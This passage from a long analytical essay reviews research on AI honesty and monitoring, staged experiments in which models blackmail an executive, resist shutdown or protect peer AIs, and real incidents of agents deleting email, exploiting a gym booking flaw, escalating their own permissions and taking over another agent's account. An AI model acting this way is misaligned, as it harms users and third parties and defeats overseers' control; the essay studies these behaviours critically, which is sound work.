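A network may represent something it never reports. The problem of training an AI to report what it knows, including facts its developers can't check, is called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that a broad class of training methods can't guarantee a solution.

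One of their examples is a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, with a human engineer marking its answers. It could learn to report whether the code works, or to predict what the engineer would conclude. If the engineer is right about every example in training, both policies score perfectly. They give different answers later, on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. A training method that is based only on behaviour, and doesn't favour one equally capable system over another, may produce either policy. If the engineer makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, the outcome is worse, because a fully capable system will imitate the engineer.

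The theorem shows that perfect feedback doesn't guarantee honesty, but it gives no probability of failure. Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. Their criticism isn't wholly independent, since Francis Rhys Ward co-wrote both papers.

Scientist AI does have features that might favour the honest policy. It would record the engineer's verdict as a claim, so it would not treat a mistaken verdict as fact. The Explainer has to state its reasons in words, and the predictor assigns a probability to each one. The statement "this code is correct" must also fit with test results, other engineers' opinions and what the program does when it runs. A hidden meaning such as "the engineer would approve this code" should fit all that evidence less well. For a bug that no test or person has caught, however, the evidence doesn't distinguish between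 the two meanings, and the predictor has to generalise the right one from easier cases.

Bengio and colleagues accept that they have only partly solved the problem, because a network may hold beliefs that it can't express in words. Their safety argument allows for unreported knowledge as long as it doesn't lead to coordinated errors about harm. The summary of Bengio's talk says that such a system may withhold knowledge but "won't lie", which is a stronger claim than the bound supports. The bound supports only the claim that a predictor is unlikely to mislead people on the scale a major harm requires, and only if both factors are small.

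### From a design to a working system

The 2026 paper reports no experiments and gives only requirements for important parts of the design. For example, Bengio and colleagues specify what the software that sorts texts into claims and facts must achieve, but they don't provide an algorithm for it. Developers would also have to train the predictor from scratch rather than start from an existing language model, though Bengio and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning an existing model with their objective could provide some early evidence. Exact posteriors are unattainable for most real questions, so their claims about accuracy hold only as data and computing power grow.

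They describe how researchers could test their claim that R_shell is small. A team could train many predictors and search narrow loss bands for dangerous ones. Finding many in a single band would refute the claim, but finding none would not confirm it, because a team that examined a thousand predictors would almost certainly miss the dangerous ones if they made up only one in a million.

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* doubts that the design could do good science even if somebody built it. It argues that a system cannot tell whether two things occur together because one causes the other or because they share a cause, unless it has causal assumptions or can act. A commenter replied that some useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes usually precede their effects. The author thought this would not get the system far, and that it would end up indexing what people already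 know.

This objection is too strong as a claim about what is possible, because the data can include other people's experiments. Bengio and colleagues also allow scientists or the scaffold to run new experiments and add the results to the data for a later training run. The objection is more convincing as a claim about competition, because a rival laboratory whose system chose its own experiments and learned from them at once would probably make faster progress. Gwern expected agents to outperform tools for the same reason.

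### Agents built around the predictor

The critic also objects that someone who asks Scientist AI how to cure cancer might receive a plan that involves building an agent. Yudkowsky saw much the same problem in Karnofsky's planner. Scientist AI adds a check in which the scaffold can query the predictor about what would happen if people received the plan. The check works only if the evidence is good enough for the predictor to predict the danger, and people could still build the agent without consulting the predictor.

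Bengio told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he had focused too much on safe oracles when explaining the idea, while the world is demanding and building systems with goals. In the short term, he would use the predictor to improve the monitors that companies already place around agents they don't trust. Lu and Bengio give the example of an agent that proposes a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair the flaw, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. Separate software then compares these estimates with fixed limits to decide whether the agent may proceed.

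The bound has little bearing on this arrangement, because it concerns errors that training happens to produce, whereas an agent can search for errors to exploit. Suppose the predictor wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand. If an agent submits a thousand such plans, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 63 percent. This can happen even if the predictor has no hidden goal and its errors are uncoordinated. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of such agents to future work, along with the problem of people who craft questions to mislead the predictor.

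## Office agents in staged dilemmas, with and without a goal

An agent that looks for plans its monitor will wrongly approve must already be pursuing something its developers don't want. Researchers have tried to find out when language models pursue such aims by placing them in fictional workplaces, giving them a chance to do something nobody authorised, and changing one feature of the situation at a time. Unlike the maze theorems, which count the goals an agent might have, these experiments record what particular models do. The most useful feature to change is whether the model has an explicit goal.

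Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), the best-known experiment of this kind, tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Each model played "Alex", an AI that oversaw email at a fictional company. Alex could read the company's messages and send its own without approval. In the main scenario, it learned from the emails that an executive called Kyle was having an affair. In some versions, it also learned that the company would replace it with another model later that day.

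Email is Alex's assigned channel. If Alex threatens to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the replacement, it uses only the software it was given but still goes beyond its channel, because it coerces a person instead of doing its job.

In an early demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 operated a simulated email program and found both pieces of information. It listed five options, including accepting the shutdown and asking Kyle to discuss it, then sent him a veiled threat. Nobody had told it to blackmail anyone. For the larger experiment, Anthropic supplied the emails as text so it could run the scenario many times.

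### Four versions of the same inbox

Anthropic varied two features of the story, one of which was whether it included a goal conflict. In most versions with a conflict, the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) gave Alex a primary goal of serving American interests, while the emails showed the company turning towards a global outlook. In versions without a conflict, Alex had no assigned goal, and nothing indicated that it disagreed with the company's leaders.

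The other feature was the threat of replacement. Where there was no threat, the emails stated clearly that Alex would stay.

With both features present, the new model had the opposite goal, so Alex could expect its mission to end when it was replaced. This is close to Russell's coffee machine, which has to stay on to fetch the coffee. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle 96 percent of the time. Eleven of the 16 models did so at least 65 percent of the time, Claude Opus 3 did so 51 percent of the time, and the other four did so 15 percent of the time or less. One of those four, Llama 4 Maverick, blackmailed nobody until Anthropic made a small addition to the prompt, which raised its rate to 12 percent.

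Anthropic saw no misconduct from any model when there was neither a goal conflict nor a threat to the model's survival. Either one alone was enough to produce some misconduct. A goal conflict could lead a model to harm the company even when the model's own position was secure.

The version with only a threat bears most directly on whether an AI would overstep without a goal. In it, Anthropic described the new model as a better performer with the same priorities, so replacing Alex would not have harmed any goal it had been given. Some models still misbehaved. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, a LessWrong post, observes that this result seemed to hint at an instinct for self-preservation.

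A more ordinary explanation is that the system prompt's wording may have led to the self-preservation. In an informal test that appears in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Wyatt Walls found signs that the behavior depended on one line about the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. One informal test is weak evidence, but such a line suggests to a model that it has goals and that continuing to pursue them matters, even if the prompt doesn't name any.

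Anthropic also tested a scenario in which a model could leak a military contractor's blueprints to a competitor, and a more artificial one in which it could let an executive die. LawAI, a legal research organisation, reports that DeepSeek-R1 let the executive die 94 percent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 always accepted its replacement. Models often did such things despite direct orders not to.

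### Models that expect to be shut down during a task

In a much simpler test, the research group Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and carried on answering.

*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* describes Palisade's first experiments, in which OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade then added an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown, three OpenAI models still resisted in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

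*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews a later version of Palisade's shutdown test with 13 models. Without an instruction about shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted it between 88 and 95 percent of the time. An instruction to comply in the user's message reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when Palisade specified that it should allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its task. Telling it that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction" reduced this to 2 percent.

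However, Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93 to 97 percent under an instruction with the same phrase. The difference may be due to placement, since Palisade tried its instructions in both the user's message and the system prompt. If so, the same words can nearly eliminate resistance in one position and have no useful effect in the other.

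### An ambiguous instruction or an instrumental goal

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines why models resist shutdown, using a similar test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to collect several maths problems and submit all the answers at the end. A shutdown before then would stop the model from finishing its user's task.

In 7 percent of 1,000 runs, Gemini accepted the shutdown by immediately requesting the next problem. DeepMind counted every other response as a failure, including trying to submit the answers early, so this rate isn't comparable with Palisade's. Compliance rose to 84 percent when the user's message included a warning that a shutdown might come and an instruction to comply. In the remaining runs, Gemini always mentioned completing the task or saving its progress in its written reasoning.

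The researchers then told Gemini that the shutdown instruction took precedence over everything else and that complying meant continuing to request problems. Gemini now complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied in all 1,000 runs when told it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, a threat that should have provoked a survival drive if Gemini had one. With the same wording, o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs.

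In another control experiment, DeepMind used the original wording but asked for the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. This matches LeCun's prediction that a coffee machine would not resist shutdown once it had delivered the coffee.

Seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs doesn't rule out rare resistance. A model that resisted in 0.3 percent of runs would still have about a 5 percent chance of showing none in 1,000. DeepMind accepts that resistance could reappear with more runs or in a modified test, and that a mild preference for self-preservation remains possible. It argues that ambiguous instructions explain the results well enough that the test provides little evidence of such a preference. It regards the behaviour more as a sign of accident risk, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm, than as a sign of a model pursuing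 its own agenda.

Palisade's researchers agree with much of this. They say they never claimed the models had a general will to survive, and they attribute the resistance largely to something like a drive to complete the task. But they point out that the instruction about precedence did not eliminate resistance in every model they tested. They also argue that somebody who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes or produces almost any behaviour, so readers need to know how hard the researchers searched. Palisade says it saw resistance in roughly the second set-up it tried.

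A commenter on DeepMind's post argued that "ambiguity" was the wrong diagnosis. If a model stays on because it can't finish its task when switched off, it is following the logic of instrumental convergence. A clear order may override that reasoning without removing it, and developers can't forbid every harmful step that might help with a task.

One of the DeepMind researchers replied by distinguishing narrow from general instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because it would keep the model from finishing its current task. In the general kind, training has made the model preserve itself whatever its task. The researcher thought the narrow kind, together with ordinary instruction-following, fully explained the results. The commenter didn't think the distinction made much difference to the danger, since a model could work out in each conversation that staying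 on was useful.

An AI with no assigned goal might still resist if it has a general tendency to preserve itself. If it resists only because of its present task, it has no reason to resist once it finishes the task or the user withdraws it. DeepMind's control experiment supports the view that these three models resisted only because of their task, at least in this setting.

### How much a staged scenario can prove

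Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute criticised this line of research in *Lessons from a Chimp*, comparing it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They recall that a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, which researchers took as evidence of language. Later Herb Terrace, a psychologist who was at first enthusiastic, studied recordings of his own chimpanzee and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting its signs.

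Summerfield and colleagues think scenarios like Anthropic's may prompt models in a similar way. Anthropic had implied that employees had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were unreachable, and that anyone who might replace Kyle agreed with him, which left blackmail as the obvious move. Summerfield and colleagues conclude that such a result shows a model can behave unethically but gives little indication of how often it would do so in a less contrived setting.

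They also object that the menacing story can make an ordinary finding look alarming. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert but has information that another is better, and it switches between them. Nobody would call this a danger to humanity, but a model that switches between finishing its maths and shutting down may be doing the same thing. They add that a model playing a blackmailer may resemble an actor playing a gangster, whose performance doesn't reveal how he behaves offstage.

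Anthropic had acknowledged much of this in its own account. It closed off the harmless options so that any misconduct would take one form that it could compare across models. It reported that models preferred ethical ways of reaching their goals when these were available, and that it knew of no such misconduct in real deployments at the time. Anthropic wanted to warn people about a possible failure, and showing that the failure can occur is enough for that purpose.

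Comparing the four versions of the inbox also answers part of the criticism. All four had the same invented company and the same affair, so these features can't explain why models misbehaved in three versions and not in the fourth. Role-play remains a possible explanation, though, because the threat and the goal conflict also make the emails read more like a thriller. A model that was continuing the story plausibly might blackmail Kyle only in the versions where blackmail seemed to fit the plot. If a company connected such a model to its email, a real person would still receive the threat.

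If models recognise a test, their behaviour in it may be a poor guide to their behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic asked Claude to decide, before acting, whether its situation was a test or a real deployment. Claude misbehaved more in runs where it said the situation was real. This counts against the idea that models blackmail people only because they know nobody will be hurt. The result isn't conclusive, because Anthropic sorted the runs by what Claude had written, and whatever made Claude call a situation real may also have made it more likely to act drastically.

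DeepMind found a different pattern in the shutdown test. Without an advance warning to comply, Gemini failed to comply in about 930 runs, and in 33 percent of these it wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. With the warning, failures fell to about 160, but Gemini wondered this in 89 percent of them. By these figures, failures with this suspicion fell from roughly 310 to 140, while failures without it fell from about 620 to fewer than 20.

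One of the DeepMind researchers compared this to an escape room. If a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early, a player may assume that the real puzzle is how to take the key without ending the game. Recognising a test can therefore make misconduct less likely if the model thinks it is an ethics exam, or more likely if the model thinks it is a puzzle about getting around the shutdown.

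Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but he doubts that Palisade's results are much evidence about the risk of a catastrophe. The maths task involved no serious harm, and once the instructions were clearer, the resistance came largely from Grok 4. He also warns against drawing broad conclusions from one study of one task. These are good reasons not to extrapolate to the end of humanity, but they matter less for the narrower question of whether an agent would take an unauthorised step to complete its task. Three of the 13 models did so most of the time when they had no instructions on how to treat a shutdown.

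### What newer models do in the same scenarios

Blackmail rates have fallen, at least among Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a follow-up from May 2026, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 blackmails anyone in the test. Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail up to 96 percent of the time.

Part of the improvement came from unexpectedly simple training. Anthropic found that it could reduce the misconduct to zero by training on a small set of chats in which the model advised a user about an ethical dilemma. The chats involved no tools and no dilemma of the model's own, so the model had not just rehearsed the correct response to Kyle. But developers now know these scenarios well, and a new model may recognise them from its training text.

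In less familiar scenarios, newer models still do things that nobody requested. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz asked seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to evaluate another AI or manage the files that stored it. Doing the job faithfully would lead to the other AI's shutdown. All seven showed significant rates of what the researchers call peer preservation, which Lu and Bengio attribute to imitation of human loyalty.

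In 99.7 percent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown of a peer it had worked well with. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly, refusing tasks it called unethical. Gemini 3 Pro interfered with its own shutdown in 31 percent of trials on average when a peer was present, but in 1 percent when alone.

### When the explicit goal is gone

The goal Anthropic gave the model, to serve American interests, was an ordinary one that didn't mention survival. Other prompts put more pressure on the model by stressing how important its goal was. Google DeepMind tested the effect of this emphasis in March 2026. Kahn reports that the team traced the earlier blackmail and shutdown results largely to prompts that included it. Without it, the risk that a model would scheme or commit sabotage to preserve itself fell to almost nothing. The team also noted that companies almost never write such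 prompts.

A larger comparison, *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026), still found some scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal that conflicts with what people want. It measured how often agents schemed across 400 scenarios in which they had a harmless short task, such as auditing a bank's security, and a set of software tools. The agents were older models, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

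The agents schemed in 74 to 81 percent of runs when given an explicit long-term goal, and in 22 to 32 percent when given neither a goal nor any pressure. Pressure alone, such as a warning that the agent would lose its contract if it found nothing serious, added only 2 to 8 percentage points. Ruan and colleagues take the rate without a goal or pressure as evidence that some agents can infer a useful but unwanted strategy from their role, task and tools.

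The long-term goals in this comparison were ones such as self-preservation, self-improvement and influence. The bank auditor, for example, had a goal of making sure the bank kept using it. An agent that pursues such a goal is following an instruction to seek security or power, so the high rate doesn't show that ordinary goals lead agents to seek either.

The low rate may be an overestimate. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it when given a goal and a hint. An AI judge then decided which runs counted as scheming, and it could count a run based on the agent's written reasoning even if the agent took no harmful action.

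The judge's reported accuracy is another reason for doubt. When Ruan and colleagues compared its verdicts with people's on a sample of runs, it missed no scheming, and its accuracy and precision were both 83 percent. Precision is the share of flagged runs that really were scheming. Correctly cleared runs count toward accuracy but not precision, so if the judge had cleared even one innocent run, its accuracy would have been higher than its precision. So it wrongly flagged every run in the sample that people considered innocent. It did clear most runs in the condition without a goal, but some of the 22 to 32 percent it flagged there are probably false alarms.

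Peer preservation is harder to attribute to an explicit goal. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the prompts did not mention protecting the peer or stress the importance of the assigned task. Protecting the peer also worked against that task. Song does not know what causes the behaviour, but her team's possible explanations include role-play, patterns in the training data, and safety training that has made models too broadly averse to harm.

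Removing the explicit goal therefore eliminates most of the misconduct in these experiments, and all of it in the simplest shutdown test. Where the clearest misconduct remains, the scenario still contains something a model might treat as worth protecting, such as its own position or another AI. Even without a goal in the prompt, the model keeps whatever habits it acquired in training, and those may be enough to make it act.

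## Personal assistants that exceeded their instructions

In February 2026 an AI assistant began deleting the email of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. She had told it to look through her inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to". Nobody had staged the incident. The assistant ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model operate a user's computer and online accounts. Yue described what happened in posts that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog.

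That instruction made the agent the kind of planner Karnofsky had described, with a list of suggestions as its assigned channel. But unlike Google Maps, which cannot steer the car, OpenClaw could delete mail, and the only restriction on doing so was a sentence in its instructions.

Yue's screenshots show the agent running commands to move old messages to the trash, one of them with a comment about looping until everything old was gone. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. she asked what it was doing and told it three times to stop, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, but *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes hundreds of emails deleted or archived.

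### An instruction lost in compression

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. When a long job fills the context, programs like OpenClaw replace the earlier text with a shorter version, a step known as compaction. Yue had used the same workflow on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the agent lost her original instruction in the process.

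If she is right, compaction left the model with a description of a cleaning job in which nothing forbade it to delete anything, so it didn't override a rule. An agent with a drive in Omohundro's sense, one that needed the emails gone for some purpose of its own, would have looked for a way to delete them while the instruction was still in its context. An agent that has lost an instruction should comply again once somebody restores it. Yue's weeks with the test inbox are a rough control, because the agent had the instruction and followed it, though the two inboxes also differed in size and content. *The Agent Knew* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a controlled test. Agents built on open models broke a policy when they had not checked it, but did so in only one of 95 cases after they saw that it forbade the action.

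The loss of the original instruction during compaction can't explain why the agent failed to obey Yue's orders to stop, because she sent them after the deletions had begun. The model may not have received her messages until it had finished a batch of commands, or it may have received them and carried on. The screenshots are compatible with both. Yue was unsure of the full cause. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had previously removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's configuration files, and thought she might have missed one.

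SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts that she later asked the agent whether it remembered being told to wait, and it replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction. The reply is poor evidence that the agent knowingly disobeyed, or that the instruction was still in its context while it was deleting. Her question told the model that there had been such an instruction, and chatbots tend to agree with upset users.

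A lost instruction also explains only why nothing held the agent back. Without clear orders, the agent could have stopped and asked for some, but it finished the job as it then understood it. This suggests that its training, or a leftover line in its configuration, favoured acting over asking.

### A gym class and two web forms

Six months later, another OpenClaw agent overstepped, though it had not lost any instructions. Andrew, a Melbourne man who works for a company that sells AI products, was running the program with Anthropic's Claude as its model. NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System*, which follows a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC, says he asked it to book a popular morning class. The agent found a flaw in the gym's booking software and used it to book him months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a different class and asked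 whether it was possible to move him to the top. The agent told him it had already removed another customer from the list. When he asked it to reverse this, it said it couldn't.

The booking system did not check that the person cancelling a reservation had made it. Business Today's *AI assistant hacks gym booking system in first known Australian autonomous cyberattack* quotes the agent as saying that it tested this on the customer in first place and "it actually went through".

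The agent broke no explicit rule of Andrew's, because nobody had told it to leave other customers alone. It pursued a result he had at least raised, but used a method he hadn't assigned. Reports differ on whether he requested that result. In Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), he asks the agent to move him up the list, while in NDTV's version he asks only if it can be done. If NDTV's version is right, the agent answered a question by carrying out an irreversible act. Guidance from Australia's cyber-security agency (ASD, 2026) described the removal as achieving the task "in an unintended way that the user didn't explicitly approve".

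The agent also did less than single-minded pursuit of the goal would have required. Cancelling one reservation moved Andrew from fourth place to third. An agent determined to get him to the top had a reason to cancel the other two as well, and the same flaw would presumably have let it. Stopping after one fits its description of the cancellation as a test. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* adds that the agent apologised and that Andrew then had it write to the software's supplier about the flaw.

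One of two incidents involving Anthropic's models and web forms occurred in July 2026. According to Mint, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them. On a Philadelphia police page, it submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide. It is debatable whether the model left its channel, since its instructions were to perform tasks on the pages it received, but the people who designed the exercise presumably never meant it to reach detectives.

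In the other incident, which Anthropic described in a blog post, an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice version of a government form. The practice version either failed to open or closed by accident, so the model went to the real website and submitted the real form. This was very close to the assigned task, but the task had specified a practice version to keep the model away from the real one.

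### One run in five

A handful of incidents can't show how often agents overstep or what makes them more likely to do it. To measure this, Zhang, Li and colleagues at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina built a benchmark, described in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026). They turned 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded a user's instruction into 286 tasks in ten settings, including travel, finance and healthcare.

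Each task has a "contract" that defines the agent's authority. It records the user's instruction, what counts as completing it, and at least one specific action outside it. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and allows it to consult an online forum, but not to post there from the user's account. An agent that posts has exceeded its authority even if it fixes the error and nobody is harmed. The test software doesn't block the forbidden action, and the agent can always complete the task without it. Another language model plays the user and answers the agent's questions, but never warns it unprompted.

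Zhang and colleagues tested GLM 5.3, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at low and high reasoning effort. They ran each model in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). The agent took a forbidden action in 19.2 percent of the 6,864 runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. The harness accounted for some of this variation. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol took a forbidden action in 10.5 percent of runs in OpenAI's harness and 17.8 percent in Anthropic's.

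The 19.2 percent is a rate for awkward situations, and agents probably exceed their authority less often on ordinary errands. Every task is based on a known failure and contains some pressure that might lead an agent to overstep. In 118 of the 286 tasks, that pressure is a malicious message from a third party. The rate therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. The true rate in these awkward situations could be higher than 19.2 percent, since the researchers counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance.

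Comparisons within the benchmark are more useful than the total. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5 percent of runs under ordinary pressures, such as a vague request or a tempting shortcut, and in 17.6 percent when somebody had planted a malicious instruction. Developers have worked hard to make agents resist planted instructions, which may explain the difference. Agents overstepped in 17.9 percent of runs when the forbidden action would cause direct harm and in 20.8 percent when it would not, but a gap of that size could easily be chance.

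More reasoning made almost no difference overall, because its effects on different models cancelled out. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of overstepping fell from 17.0 to 13.9 percent at high effort, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2 to 19.6. Agents overstepped about as often in runs where they completed the task (19.1 percent) as in runs where they didn't (19.7 percent, by the paper's counts), so they weren't overstepping mainly because success required it. In one unfinished run, Gemini had to find a quarterly target in its workspace. It searched folders outside the workspace and read a private finance file before running out of steps.

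The researchers also ran 30 of the tasks three times with each combination. The agent overstepped at least once in 24.3 percent of these sets of three. If every run had an independent 19.2 percent chance of overstepping, the figure would be about 47 percent. So if the 30 tasks were typical, much of the overstepping came from particular agents that repeatedly overstepped on particular tasks. This looks more like a consistent misreading of certain situations than occasional lapses.

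The benchmark did not include OpenClaw, and each run had a five-minute limit, so it can't reproduce weeks of work in a real mailbox. But one of its 14 kinds of pressure resembles Yue's case. In it, the agent is given so much material that it loses an early detail that set the limits of the job.

### Incidents that users posted online

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London, looked for evidence from ordinary use. They collected 3.39 million posts from X that mentioned AI alongside words suggesting misbehaviour or alarm and included an image or a link to a chat. An inexpensive language model narrowed these to 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence of "scheming-related" behaviour, which includes any action against a user's intentions, whether or not the AI concealed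 it. It gave 895 posts a score of at least 5, and removing duplicates left 698 incidents from October 2025 to March 2026.

The 183,420 items are posts that a filter had already marked as suspicious, so dividing the 698 incidents by that number doesn't give a failure rate. The paper's abstract calls the items transcripts, and people who repeat the figures sometimes imply that 698 of 183,420 conversations went wrong. Of the 698 incidents, 516 received the lowest qualifying score, which the researchers gave to clear evidence that was partial, concerned something minor or raised doubts about credibility. Only one scored 8, and none scored 9.

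Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. ITWeb, a South African technology news site, takes this to suggest that the researchers were measuring behaviour rather than attention. But the comparison corrects only for how much people talked about misbehaving AI, not for how much they used agents. If five times as many people gave an agent access to their files, incidents could rise fivefold without any change in how each agent behaved. OpenClaw and several more capable models came out during those months, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues list wider adoption and changes in reporting among the possible causes.

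Accounts of the centre's later figures differ on whether incidents are still rising. ITWeb reports that the overall rise has levelled off, while higher-severity incidents have increased from 1.9 to 14.1 per 30 days. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary, gives more than 300 incidents for July 2026, nearly double the figure for June. The first study found 319 in the month to 12 March. If the centre counted the same way throughout, incidents in July roughly returned to their early spring level, which fits a levelling off better than a record surge.

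ITWeb also reports that the share of incidents with a severity score of 7 or more grew from 1.9 to 6.1 percent, which is more worrying if the behaviour itself became more serious. But on the original scale, a 7 required strong, verifiable evidence as well as more serious behaviour. If the later analysis used that scale, some of the increase may have come from users documenting incidents better.

Posts on X can't be used to estimate how often assistants exceed their instructions, because people share dramatic failures and rarely mention an assistant that waited for permission. Many posters are programmers, so coding agents dominate the examples, and a company whose agent deletes a database may prefer not to disclose it. A screenshot can be fake or omit the instruction that would explain the agent's behaviour. The collected posts do show that assistants overstep outside laboratories, in many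 products and without anyone trying to provoke it.

### Why the agents overstepped

Lost, vague or misread instructions are the best-supported explanation for the most damaging incidents. In one, a user told Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear a cache, and it deleted everything on a drive, including years of photographs. Nothing about the incident suggests that the agent had its own reason to empty the drive. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that failures of understanding may explain the worst losses in their collection better than any hidden aim. The benchmark is consistent with this, since ordinary pressures were enough to make agents overstep. But Zhang and colleagues give no separate rates for their 14 kinds of pressure, so readers can't tell how much of the 19.2 percent came from unclear instructions.

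Other agents exceeded limits that were still in their context. OpenAI's coding agent Codex noted in its written reasoning that it was in read-only mode, then raised its own permissions and wrote a file. A Gemini agent that was only allowed to plan started a second agent that could make the changes. A habit of finishing tasks can explain these cases, but forgetting can't. Shaffer Shane and colleagues speculate that specialist coding models have acquired an implicit goal of writing code, which they protect from interference. A simpler possibility is that training rewarded finished work so often that the models treat a restriction as another obstacle, like a program that won't compile. A Google DeepMind researcher proposed a similar explanation for shutdown resistance, called narrow instrumental convergence, in which the agent protects only its present task. The evidence for such a habit is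 fairly good, though much of it consists of screenshots of behavior that nobody has tested under controlled conditions.

Some agents seem to have guessed wrongly what their users wanted, as Andrew's may have done when it took his question for a request. If wrong guesses are a common cause, agents that ask first should overstep less. In the benchmark, agents that consulted the simulated user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for the rest. These figures understate the difference, because in 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and asked the user something, it asked only afterwards. Excluding those 214 from the paper's counts leaves 2,034 runs in which the agent asked before doing anything forbidden, and it later overstepped in 99 of them, or about 5 percent.

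Part of that gap comes from how the comparison was made, because an agent that oversteps on its first move has had no chance to ask. The simulated user also refused every forbidden proposal, whereas a busy person might approve one without reading it. The figures are therefore evidence that guessing is a cause of overstepping, but not a measure of how many oversteps a question would have prevented.

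The evidence is weakest for agents that pursue resources or influence, though Shaffer Shane and colleagues list several cases under "power seeking". An agent that was supposed to retrieve a verification code signed up for an email service and began obtaining an access key for itself. It may have opened the email account simply as a way to get the code. Another agent recommended a design that kept it in charge of other agents, and admitted to a "control bias" when its user challenged it. That admission is weak evidence, for the same reason as the reply Yue received.

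The collection's highest-scoring incident is a clearer attempt to influence somebody. An agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. Its owner later released the agent's standing instructions, which did not appear designed to produce such an attack. Influencing Shambaugh would have served the agent's task of getting the code accepted. The agent may also have been copying the many programmers who have written angry posts after a rejection.

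One case is harder to explain as part of a task. After an operator withdrew an agent's access to the chat service Discord, the agent took over another agent's account and went on posting. Shaffer Shane and colleagues don't report whether the operator had also ended the agent's job of posting. If the job was still in place, the agent was persisting at it, as the coding agents did with theirs. If the job had ended, the agent was keeping a means of influence that it no longer had an assigned use for.

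## Test agents that acted on real organisations

Developers and outside evaluators measure a model's hacking ability by asking it to break into a simulated computer network. The assigned channel is wide because the agent can run commands and write its own programs, but the evaluators intend every attack to stay inside the simulation. In July 2026, agents in several of these tests acted on real people and companies. These agents left much fuller records, often including their written reasoning, than the personal assistants that mishandled people's email and gym bookings, so investigators could examine the causes more closely.

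### Invented people and a real maintainer

That month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag, according to OpenAI (2026), which developed one of the models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs.

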